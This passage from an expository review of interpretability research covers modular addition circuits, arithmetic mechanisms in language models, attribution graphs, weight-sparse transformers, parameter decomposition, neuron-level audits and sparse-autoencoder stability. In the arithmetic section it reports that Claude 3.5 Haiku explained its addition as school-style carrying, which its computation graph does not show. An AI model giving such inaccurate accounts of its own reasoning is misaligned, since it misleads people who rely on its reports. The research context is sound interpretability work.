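which is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the two numbers are. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 10 and 3 is at 15°, half of 30°, but it is only 0.26 from the centre, so the signal is about a quarter as strong as the clock's. For 9 and 3 the midpoint is the centre itself, and the same is true of 10 and 4, although the answers are 12 o'clock and 2 o'clock. The network gets round this by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

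The fixed-attention network's logits did depend on the distance between the inputs. On a scale where 0 means the distance explains all the variation in the correct logits and 1 means it explains none, that network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the fixed-attention network's embeddings, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its logits and the clock formula 75%. As they moved gradually from fixed to learned attention, the networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza method to the clock method.

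Many of Zhong and colleagues' networks fitted neither description. By their strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, and only 6–12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which they left for future study.

### One explanation at two levels

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proposed a common account based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Several numbers from 0 to 90 leave remainder 3 when divided by 7, and several leave remainder 10 when divided by 13, but by that theorem only one number, 10, does both. Each frequency in a network narrows down the answer in much the same way. A frequency usually doesn't correspond to an exact divisor of the modulus, so it favours candidates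 close together on its circle without picking out an exact remainder. Together, a few frequencies favour one candidate clearly over the rest.

McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and networks with clock, pizza and plain MLP architectures all followed that pattern. In most cases they could also replace the first layer's neurons with fitted waves and keep 100% accuracy. However, their central theorem holds for any network whose neurons respond in waves, so much of this evidence supports the general claim that neurons are wave-like. Networks trained with a modulus of 66 provide more specific support, because they tended to use frequencies that correspond to exact divisors.

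In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that the clock and the pizza differ at all. They examined the inputs to the MLP neurons in two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one of each kind. A clock should place these inputs on the rim of a circle, but in both networks they filled a disc, as expected of a pizza. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, those with fixed attention and those with learned attention were almost indistinguishable by this kind of measure. The researchers conclude that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues defined it, doesn't occur naturally.

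The remainder account and the pizza are therefore one explanation at two levels. The remainder account explains why a few waves are enough to identify the answer, and the pizza explains how a layer combines two waves into one. The clock and the pizza are competing explanations, because they differ on what that layer computes and which sums are hardest. The geometry fits the pizza better in both architectures. But the logits of Zhong and colleagues' two networks depended on distance to very different degrees, which a shared disc in the first layer doesn't explain.

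The three phases of grokking remain valid whichever formula is right, because both contain $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ and the progress measures depend only on the presence of waves in $a+b$, not on how the network produces them.

### From a closed table to ordinary text

There are good reasons to doubt that language models learn addition this way. Nanda and colleagues' network saw each of its 3,830 training pairs about 10,000 times before it generalised, whereas a language model sees most of its text once or a few times. The long gap between memorising and generalising also depends on scarce data. When Nanda and colleagues trained on enough pairs, training and test loss fell together, without grokking.

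The small network also had nothing else to learn, so weight decay could keep shrinking the weights that stored memorised answers until one compact procedure remained. In pretraining, arithmetic is a tiny part of the data and shares its weights with everything else. A rough rule that works for common sums lowers the loss immediately, and there may be little pressure to replace it. Numbers in text are also unevenly distributed. Ordinary sums don't wrap round at 113, so a model that adds prices has to keep track of size, which a position on a circle doesn't record.

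### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models, mainly Llama3-8B, do arithmetic. They used prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with each number a single token. Using activation patching, they found that a few attention heads bring the numbers to the last position, where MLP blocks in the middle and late layers produce the answer. When they set everything outside this circuit to its average, the correct answer's logit, relative to the highest logit, kept 96% of its normal value. Only about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of those MLP blocks were needed to keep this percentage high.

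They then plotted each neuron's activation against the two numbers in the prompt. Many neurons showed simple patterns. One responded to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the logits of numbers in that range, including 158, the right answer here. Others responded when a number was even, or when the result had a certain remainder after division. Nikankin and colleagues call these heuristics, and propose that the model answers by adding up many small, independent increases in the right token's logit.

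An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of heuristic. Ablating all the neurons of one type lowered average accuracy from 95% to 66% on sums that heuristic should apply to, and lowered it less on other sums. That is decent causal evidence, although the researchers chose the types by looking for patterns that people would recognise. Their account of errors is less convincing, because sums the model got wrong had more matching heuristics than sums it got right, and the total push towards the correct answer was only slightly weaker for them.

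They also tracked the heuristics every 10,000 steps of Pythia-6.9B's training. The final set of neurons built up gradually, and neurons that already had their final role accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution at each checkpoint. Ablating 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero throughout training.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the mechanism emerges steadily and doesn't replace an earlier one. But the first checkpoint they studied is step 23,000, which they chose because it was the earliest at which the model was good at arithmetic. So their results describe how the mechanism developed after the model could already add, and can't rule out an abrupt start or a different mechanism before it.

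### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama3.1-8B, and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They found that the residual stream at a number's position combines a straight line with several circles:

$$\text{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\right]^\top, \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

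The fitted matrix $C$ maps these nine values into the residual stream. The circle with period 10 tracks the last digit, and the one with period 2 separates odd from even.

To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, they patched only the fitted helix for $a$ into a run with a different first number and measured how much the right answer's logit rose. They compared this with patching in the full activation, the nine directions along which the activations vary most, and a nine-term polynomial.

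| Task | Full activation | Nine main directions | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |

For addition, the helix has 86% of the effect of the full activation and does much better than the generic alternatives. It does worse than the nine main directions on multiplication and division, so models probably represent numbers in other ways too.

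Kantamneni and Tegmark report that attention heads in layers 9–14 of GPT-J copy the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last position, that MLP blocks 14–18 then build a helix for $a+b$, and that blocks 19–27 turn it into an answer. They take the helix for $a+b$ as compelling evidence that the models use the clock algorithm, but say they could not isolate the trigonometric step that would create it. If the model simply represents numbers as helices, any method of finding the sum could produce a helix for $a+b$. For example, heuristics that recognise pairs of final digits could produce the period-10 circle without trigonometry.

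The evidence therefore supports a helical code for numbers much better than it supports the clock. A helical code is also compatible with most of what Nikankin and colleagues found. A neuron that responds to a wave of period 10 in $a+b$ will look like a heuristic for sums with a certain last digit, and one that responds to a slow wave will look like a heuristic for a range. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with fitted waves of this kind, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with those neurons' real inputs. Researchers still disagree about whether the neurons together carry out one systematic operation or a collection of partial ones.

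### Two paths to 95

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic, shows how partial operations can combine to produce an exact answer. Lindsey and colleagues examined it in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) using attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another and the output. The method comes from *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, and uses a more interpretable substitute for the model's MLP blocks.

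For 36 + 59, the graph contains two main paths. One estimates the answer as roughly 92. The other uses only the last digits. In this path, a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 promotes answers ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the only number ending in 5 within a few units of 92. The last-digit feature behaves like an entry in a memorised addition table. It was also active when the model worked out the year of a journal volume, although the text contained no written sum.

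When asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The graph does not show this procedure, so the model's explanation of its own arithmetic is poor evidence of how it calculates.

This arrangement partly resembles the helix, in which circles with different periods together identify the answer. A circle with period 10 gives the last digit but doesn't distinguish 95 from 85, while a circle with period 100 gives the approximate size but barely separates 95 from 94. The table-like feature is more like the heuristics, because it covers one combination of digits and a model would need other features for the rest.

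### What newer work settles

No study from 2026 settles the question, but some narrow it down. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that periodic structure is universal in language models' number representations, but that numbers can be linearly separated by their remainders only with certain data, architectures, tokenisers and optimisers. Finding periodic structure in a model's embeddings is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it to add.

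The same study trained models on addition from scratch and found that the tokeniser determined whether periodic structure emerged. If a number is split into several three-digit tokens, the model has to compute each part of the answer modulo 1,000, which leads it to represent numbers on circles. If the answer is a single token, several strategies work, and the optimiser affects which representation the model learns. Nikankin and colleagues used single-token numbers, as did Kantamneni and Tegmark, and this is the setting where we should least expect every model to use the same method.

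Errors can also help tell the accounts apart. A fault in the estimate of size should give answers that are wrong by ten but have the right last digit, while a fault in the last-digit path should give answers of about the right size with the wrong last digit. *Close enough?* (2026), which reviews this research, describes work on sums of about ten digits in which the usual error is off by one, because noise pushes an internal carry signal across the boundary between digits. It also describes evidence of separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that read three digits as one token. Longer sums may therefore depend on a method closer to the one taught in school than the method used for 36 + 59.

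Language models seem to make little use of the modular procedure, even where it would be the natural choice. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

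## Feature graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku and circuits in sparse models

The two paths to 95 in Claude 3.5 Haiku are made of learned features, while the circuits in GPT-2 are made of heads. Many researchers stopped using heads and neurons as their units because a single head or neuron can do several unrelated jobs. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes one neuron that responds to French text and another that responds to six unrelated phrases. Ablating the second neuron can show that it matters for some behaviour, but not which of its six jobs is involved. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and trained a second network to find better units.

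### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The usual explanation for such neurons is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that hold five concepts. Suppose the five directions are spaced 72° apart in the plane of the two activations. A concept present alone at strength 1 then gives a reading of 1 along its own direction and about 0.31 along the directions on either side, which later layers can ignore. But if two concepts 144° apart are present together, the reading along each of their directions is only 0.19, while the reading for the absent concept between them is 0.62. The scheme therefore works only if concepts rarely occur together. Each neuron also takes part in several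 concepts, so its activity looks jumbled.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the concepts. It has an encoder, which turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of feature activations $f$, and a decoder, which rebuilds $x$ from them:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat x = W_d f + b_d.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature, and in the simplest version every column has length 1. Training minimises

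$$L = \|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i,$$

where the first term penalises inaccuracy and the second penalises activity. With $\lambda = 0.1$, one feature at strength 3 and a squared error of 0.1 cost 0.4 in total. Five features at strength 1.2 and no error cost 0.6, so training favours the sparser description even though it is less accurate.

These features describe what a layer represents at one point, but they make it hard to trace how an MLP block computes. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain that a feature is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. They proposed the transcoder, which reads an MLP block's input and predicts the block's output, so that the transcoder's features can stand in for the block's neurons.

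Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. With $x^\ell$ for the stream at layer $\ell$ and $\hat y^\ell$ for the predicted MLP output,

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell} a^{\ell'}.$$

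JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The loss again adds a reconstruction error to a sparsity penalty, but this penalty levels off as a feature grows stronger. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

The cross-layer design shortens the graphs. If a model strengthens the same signal over successive layers, an ordinary transcoder needs a feature for each step, while a cross-layer transcoder can use one feature for all of them. On one prompt about capitals, the average path from the input to the answer had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer design, compared with 3.7 with ordinary transcoders.

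### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues build an attribution graph for one prompt and one output token in these steps:

1. Replace the MLP blocks with the transcoder's features.
2. Hold the attention patterns, and the scales used in normalisation, at the values they had when the original model processed the prompt. Each feature now affects the input of later features linearly.
3. Compute the difference between each MLP block's real output and the transcoder's version, and add it back as a constant. These constants are the error nodes. With them in place, the substitute reproduces the original model's output on this prompt exactly.
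4. Calculate the direct influence of every active feature, input token and error node on every later feature and on the output.
5. Prune the nodes and connections that contribute little.
6. Change some of the surviving features in the original model, and check whether other features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

The influence of feature $s$ on feature $t$ in the fourth step is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

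where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up every linear route between them, including routes through attention heads. Suppose a feature receives 2.0 from one source (an activation of 4 times a weight of 0.5), 1.5 from another and −0.3 from an error node. Its input before the threshold is then 3.2, and the graph accounts for all of it, though the error node's share has no explanation.

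Pruning also has to count indirect influence. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of a node's incoming influences and rescale them to sum to 1, which gives a matrix $M$. The strength of a path is the product of its steps, and the total over paths of every length is

$$M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = (I - M)^{-1} - I.$$

If one feature supplies half the input to the output token, and a second supplies 40% of the input to the first, the second feature has an influence of 0.2 through that path. Pruning typically removes about nine nodes in ten, with a 20% drop in the share of behaviour explained. The researchers then group similar features by hand and show these groups in their diagrams.

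### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues used the method on the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". A model could produce this answer by memorising a link between Dallas and Austin, or by identifying the state first.

In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that promote the name of a capital. Both paths lead to features that promote "Austin". The Dallas features also connect directly to the "Austin" features, so the model seems to use a shortcut as well as the route through Texas.

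To test the Texas step, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and inserted the California features that are active when a prompt mentions Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". When they inserted Georgia features instead, it answered "Atlanta". This is activation patching applied to features, and it is good evidence that the model uses the state's identity to find the capital. Yavuz found signs of a similar intermediate step in smaller models by swapping Simba into a question about *The Lion King*.

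Such tests check the direction of an effect more than its size. In their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues usually set a feature to the negative of its normal value, which is a stronger intervention than removing it. They also tried a range of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. They kept the attention patterns fixed, so the model could not respond to the change as fully as it normally would.

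### What the graphs leave out

Without error nodes or fixed attention, the substitute copies the original model rather poorly. The best substitute for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The test was fairly hard, because Ameisen and colleagues used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Adding the error nodes makes the substitute match the original exactly by construction, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right.

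Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. So the cases they published are the successes, and even these explain only part of what the model does. For a malware request written in scrambled capitals, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and they couldn't trace why the model refused.

Fixed attention is a more basic limitation. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally" by induction. The graph connects the first "Sally" to the answer but doesn't show why a head attended there, which is the main thing to explain about an induction head. The graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War has the same problem. It traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt and omits how the model picked out 1945.

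The graphs also leave out inactive features, which can matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer, and features for familiar people and places suppress them. If the model gives a confident wrong answer, part of the explanation may be that the "unable to answer" features were inactive.

### Replications and improvements

Anthropic released an open-source version of the method. Two Anthropic research fellows developed this version and used it to study multi-step reasoning in small open models from Google and Meta. The release lets outsiders check published graphs, but it isn't an independent replication.

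*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), from a team led by researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire, compared transcoders the team had trained on a small model, with dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 features. The number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary, and further checks indicated that the larger dictionaries were mostly splitting broad features into narrower ones. Ameisen and colleagues had already seen this problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. The number of steps in a graph, and how general each one looks, therefore depend partly on the size of the dictionary.

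Since then, researchers have worked most on attention. In July 2025 Anthropic published a way to explain attention patterns by pairs of features, one at each of the two token positions, and to add the results to the graphs. Researchers at OpenAI object that the results are rarely simple, because the relevant computation is spread over many heads. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) replaces the attention heads of GPT-2 with transcoders too, so even less of the original model remains.

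### Explaining the substitute

The central objection to attribution graphs is that they describe the transcoder, which may compute things differently from the model it imitates. Suppose part of a model doubles its input $x$, but $x$ is only ever 0 or 1 in the training text. A substitute that outputs 2 whenever $x$ is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise, matches it on that text. If an experimenter sets $x$ to 3, that part of the model outputs 6, but the substitute still outputs 2.

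Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and measured how far the substitute diverges from the original model. They made matching changes to the original and to the substitute with its error nodes. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature on the second. So an individual connection is a reasonable hypothesis, but a long chain of them needs testing at several points.

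In one case, the cross-layer design may hide a real mechanism. On a prompt about Copenhagen, graphs from an ordinary transcoder show features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder merges these steps, so if the model does work this way, the cross-layer graph can't show it.

Full decomposition is no longer the main focus of Anthropic's interpretability team. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives mostly practical reasons, such as the need to monitor current models and investigate their misbehaviour. Others still pursue full decomposition but without a substitute model, either by training models that are easier to read or by taking apart the weights of ordinary ones.

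### Training a model with few connections

At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers in which almost all the weights are zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training update, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron in these models connects to only a few others, which makes it harder to spread a concept over many neurons.

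The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they used learned masks to find the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They held everything outside the circuit at its average activation. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model with the same pretraining loss.

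The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP block, one neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark.

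OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes this circuit as both sufficient and necessary. The work on GPT-2 is a reason to be cautious about that standard, since learned masks can produce working circuits that the full model doesn't rely on. Gao and colleagues provide better evidence with a second circuit, which determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's output over all preceding tokens, and closes two brackets if the average is high enough.

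If this is right, the model should treat a long nested list as flat. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens average 0.2, but two in 40 tokens average 0.05, less than a single bracket in 10. The full, unpruned model made this mistake on long nested lists. It also closed two brackets on a flat list after the researchers put stray opening brackets in a comment. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists. This only suggests that they use a similar mechanism, but the successful prediction is strong evidence for the proposed mechanism in the sparse model, because the test didn't use the masks.

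Gao and colleagues chose three circuits for this kind of close reading because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's work. Even so, the simple description of the bracket circuit leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, and the explanation of the circuit that tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string is only partial.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, a far larger share than in ordinary models such as Pythia-70M.

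Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to reach the most capable models. They hope to find patterns in sparse models that also occur in larger models. Like the syntactic regulariser in BERT, the sparsity limit changes what training produces. The result therefore shows that a model can close strings with two neurons and one head, but ordinary models may do it differently.

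To connect the two kinds of model, researchers trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps, called bridges, that translate activations between them at every layer. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model. The ordinary model's probability of closing a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar edit, for whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. However, this method again explains the ordinary model through a substitute, in this case the sparse model.

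### Taking apart the weights

Parameter decomposition starts with an ordinary trained model and splits its weights into simple pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues write each weight matrix as a sum:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top.$$

Each term, or subcomponent, reads the input along one direction, $V_c$, and writes along another, $U_c$. The sum can have more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Many such sums are possible, so training optimizes for one in which each token needs as few subcomponents as possible.

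A separate network estimates each subcomponent's importance at each token as a value $g$ between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the subcomponent by a number $m$ between $g$ and 1. If $g$ is 1, the subcomponent stays as it is, and if $g$ is 0, it can take any value from zero to full strength. The model's predictions should barely change, whatever the values of $m$.

This requirement is much stricter than the usual test, which removes everything outside a circuit at once. Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. The usual test could treat both as irrelevant because removing them together leaves the logit unchanged, but here both count as important because removing only one changes the logit by 3. During training, the method chooses some values of $m$ at random and others adversarially, by searching for the combination that does the most damage.

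Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents, with an average of 205 at each token. The last column of the table gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
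| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important ones in full, others at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Together, the subcomponents nearly reproduce the model, but the few that the method marks as important at each token match only a much less trained version of it. In the adversarial test, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after a 20-step search for damaging values of $m$, and 25 after 160 steps. The subcomponents marked as unimportant can therefore still ruin the output in some combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness wouldn't be desirable, but it is unclear how much robustness is enough.

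The decomposition avoids the splitting seen in transcoders. It still used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents when it had one eighth as many available as in the largest run. It also balanced accuracy and sparsity better than transcoders trained in the usual way, but it had no clear advantage when the researchers trained both for the same objective.

The model has a typical previous-token head in its second layer, but other heads in that layer also attend to recent tokens. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, both spread across the heads, account for much of this behaviour. Removing their interaction from the attention scores eliminated attention to recent tokens in every head that had shown it strongly or moderately. A previous-token head may therefore be only the most visible part of a mechanism that spans the layer, in which case ablating that head alone would miss the rest.

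### The return to neurons

All these methods assume that a model's neurons are too tangled to interpret. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this assumption was mistaken. Cammarata had helped discover one of the best-known examples of superposition, an image-network circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread into dog neurons. On re-examination, no later neuron read the car information back out of that combination of neurons, so there was no sign that the network was storing it there.

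Cammarata's preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B treat each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% of these halves had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, by contrast, the median neuron in Anthropic's one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

Watching neurons through training suggested why one neuron can seem to respond to unrelated text. A neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might miss the connection. Cammarata calls this growth recursive generalisation and believes it explains most of the remaining cases.

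As Cammarata acknowledges, the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations one includes. A generous judge can find some relation between most pairs of concepts, so testing whether a description predicts what a neuron does is more informative. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses only some of its MLP blocks, called experts, on each token. Given a neuron's description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it, though the passages that didn't activate it were random text, which is easy to rule out. For strong activations, simulating the neuron from its description reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating it.

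They also removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts on each pass, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on the loss to 23 open models, and this result looks less general in light of its findings. The smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest 21.5%. The share falls with size, but the number of neurons kept is still about 20 times higher in the largest model than in the smallest, so a full account of any one prediction gets longer as models grow.

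*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, published by Anthropic in November 2026) examines both what activates neurons and what they contribute. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These contexts have little in common, but in both the neuron promotes the name "John". In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

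Neurons need no extra training, and they appear useful in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

It is less clear whether neurons are as good as learned features for tracing circuits. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders did better than neurons on all their measures of interpretability and completeness. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons can be as sparse a set of units as sparse-autoencoder features, and traced circuits through them. On the task of naming the capital of a city's state, they found small groups of neurons that link the city to the state, and could change the answer by steering them. They studied a different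 model from Claude 3.5 Haiku, but found the same intermediate step without using a transcoder. This makes it less likely that the Texas step in the Dallas example was an artefact of the transcoder. Tracing circuits through neurons still doesn't explain why an attention head attends to one word and not another, because the neurons are in the MLP blocks.

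## Features compared across seeds, checkpoints and fine-tuning

A sparse autoencoder is itself a trained network, so the features it finds may depend more on the text or the autoencoder's random initialization than on what the language model learned. Researchers need to check both possibilities before they can say that a feature appeared during training or changed in fine-tuning.

### Features in random networks

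Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. For 100 features sampled from each autoencoder, another language model described what activates the feature, then used that description to judge which marked tokens had really activated it. At the largest model size, the scores for these judgements overlapped between trained and random networks. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where each token got a new random vector every time it occurred.

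The control suggests that random networks do so well because they still give a word such as "century" a similar activation wherever it occurs. An autoencoder can therefore find a "century" feature in a network that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread increased from layer to layer in trained models, while most features in random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. They conclude that a good average description score isn't evidence that an autoencoder has found what training adds, but they don't claim that autoencoders miss it. The difference in scores between trained and random networks was clearer in small models.

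Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the autoencoder rather than the language model. Their partly randomised autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. For targeted edits of the model's knowledge, the scores were 0.73 and 0.72. In one version, training could turn each feature's direction up to 37° from its random start, so the directions were partly learned. The paper's test on artificial data is harder to dismiss. It used activations built from 3,200 known features, which varied widely in how often they occurred. Four kinds of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

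### Features that depend on the seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched the features of each pair to maximize average cosine similarity. A feature counted as shared if it had the same match by both encoder and decoder direction, with a similarity of at least 0.7. For an MLP block in Pythia-160M, 42% of 32,768 features were shared. For an MLP block in Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary four times as large, 30% were shared. With nine seeds for the Pythia block, about 35% of an autoencoder's features still appeared in none of the others.

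Some of the unshared features had clear descriptions, so any single autoencoder probably misses interpretable features. Autoencoders trained with the older penalty on total activity shared more features with each other than those that keep a fixed number of features active. Longer training also increased the overlap.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature found by one autoencoder reappeared in the others. The average was about 75%, but most features recurred in either nearly all the runs or almost none. Removing stable features damaged the autoencoder's reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features mostly responded to word fragments, punctuation and the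 like.

The unstable features also occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. For example, one autoencoder might have three features along the axes of a three-dimensional space, while another has a feature pointing equally along all three. That feature's cosine similarity with each axis is 0.58, so it matches none of them, although both autoencoders describe the same space. When a feature has no match in another run, it may therefore mean only that the two autoencoders divided the same region differently.

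### One dictionary for several checkpoints

Seed dependence makes it hard to follow a feature through training. Feature 500 in one checkpoint's autoencoder has no particular relation to feature 500 in the next checkpoint's autoencoder, and the direction for a concept may have rotated between checkpoints. Matching features by similarity is unreliable when even two autoencoders trained on the same checkpoint with different seeds learn different features.

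A crosscoder gets round this by fitting one dictionary to several checkpoints at once. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, ran the same text through 32 checkpoints of Pythia and combined the activations $a^\theta(x)$ from all of them into a single list of feature activations $f(x)$. Each checkpoint $\theta$ has its own decoder, which rebuilds that checkpoint's activations from the shared list:

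$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_\theta W_{enc}^\theta\, a^\theta(x) + b_{enc}\Big), \qquad \hat a^\theta(x) = W_{dec}^\theta f(x) + b_{dec}^\theta.$$

The function $\sigma$ sets weak activations to zero. Training minimises

$$L = \sum_\theta \|a^\theta(x) - \hat a^\theta(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_\theta \sum_i \Omega\big(f_i(x)\,\|W_{dec,i}^\theta\|\big),$$

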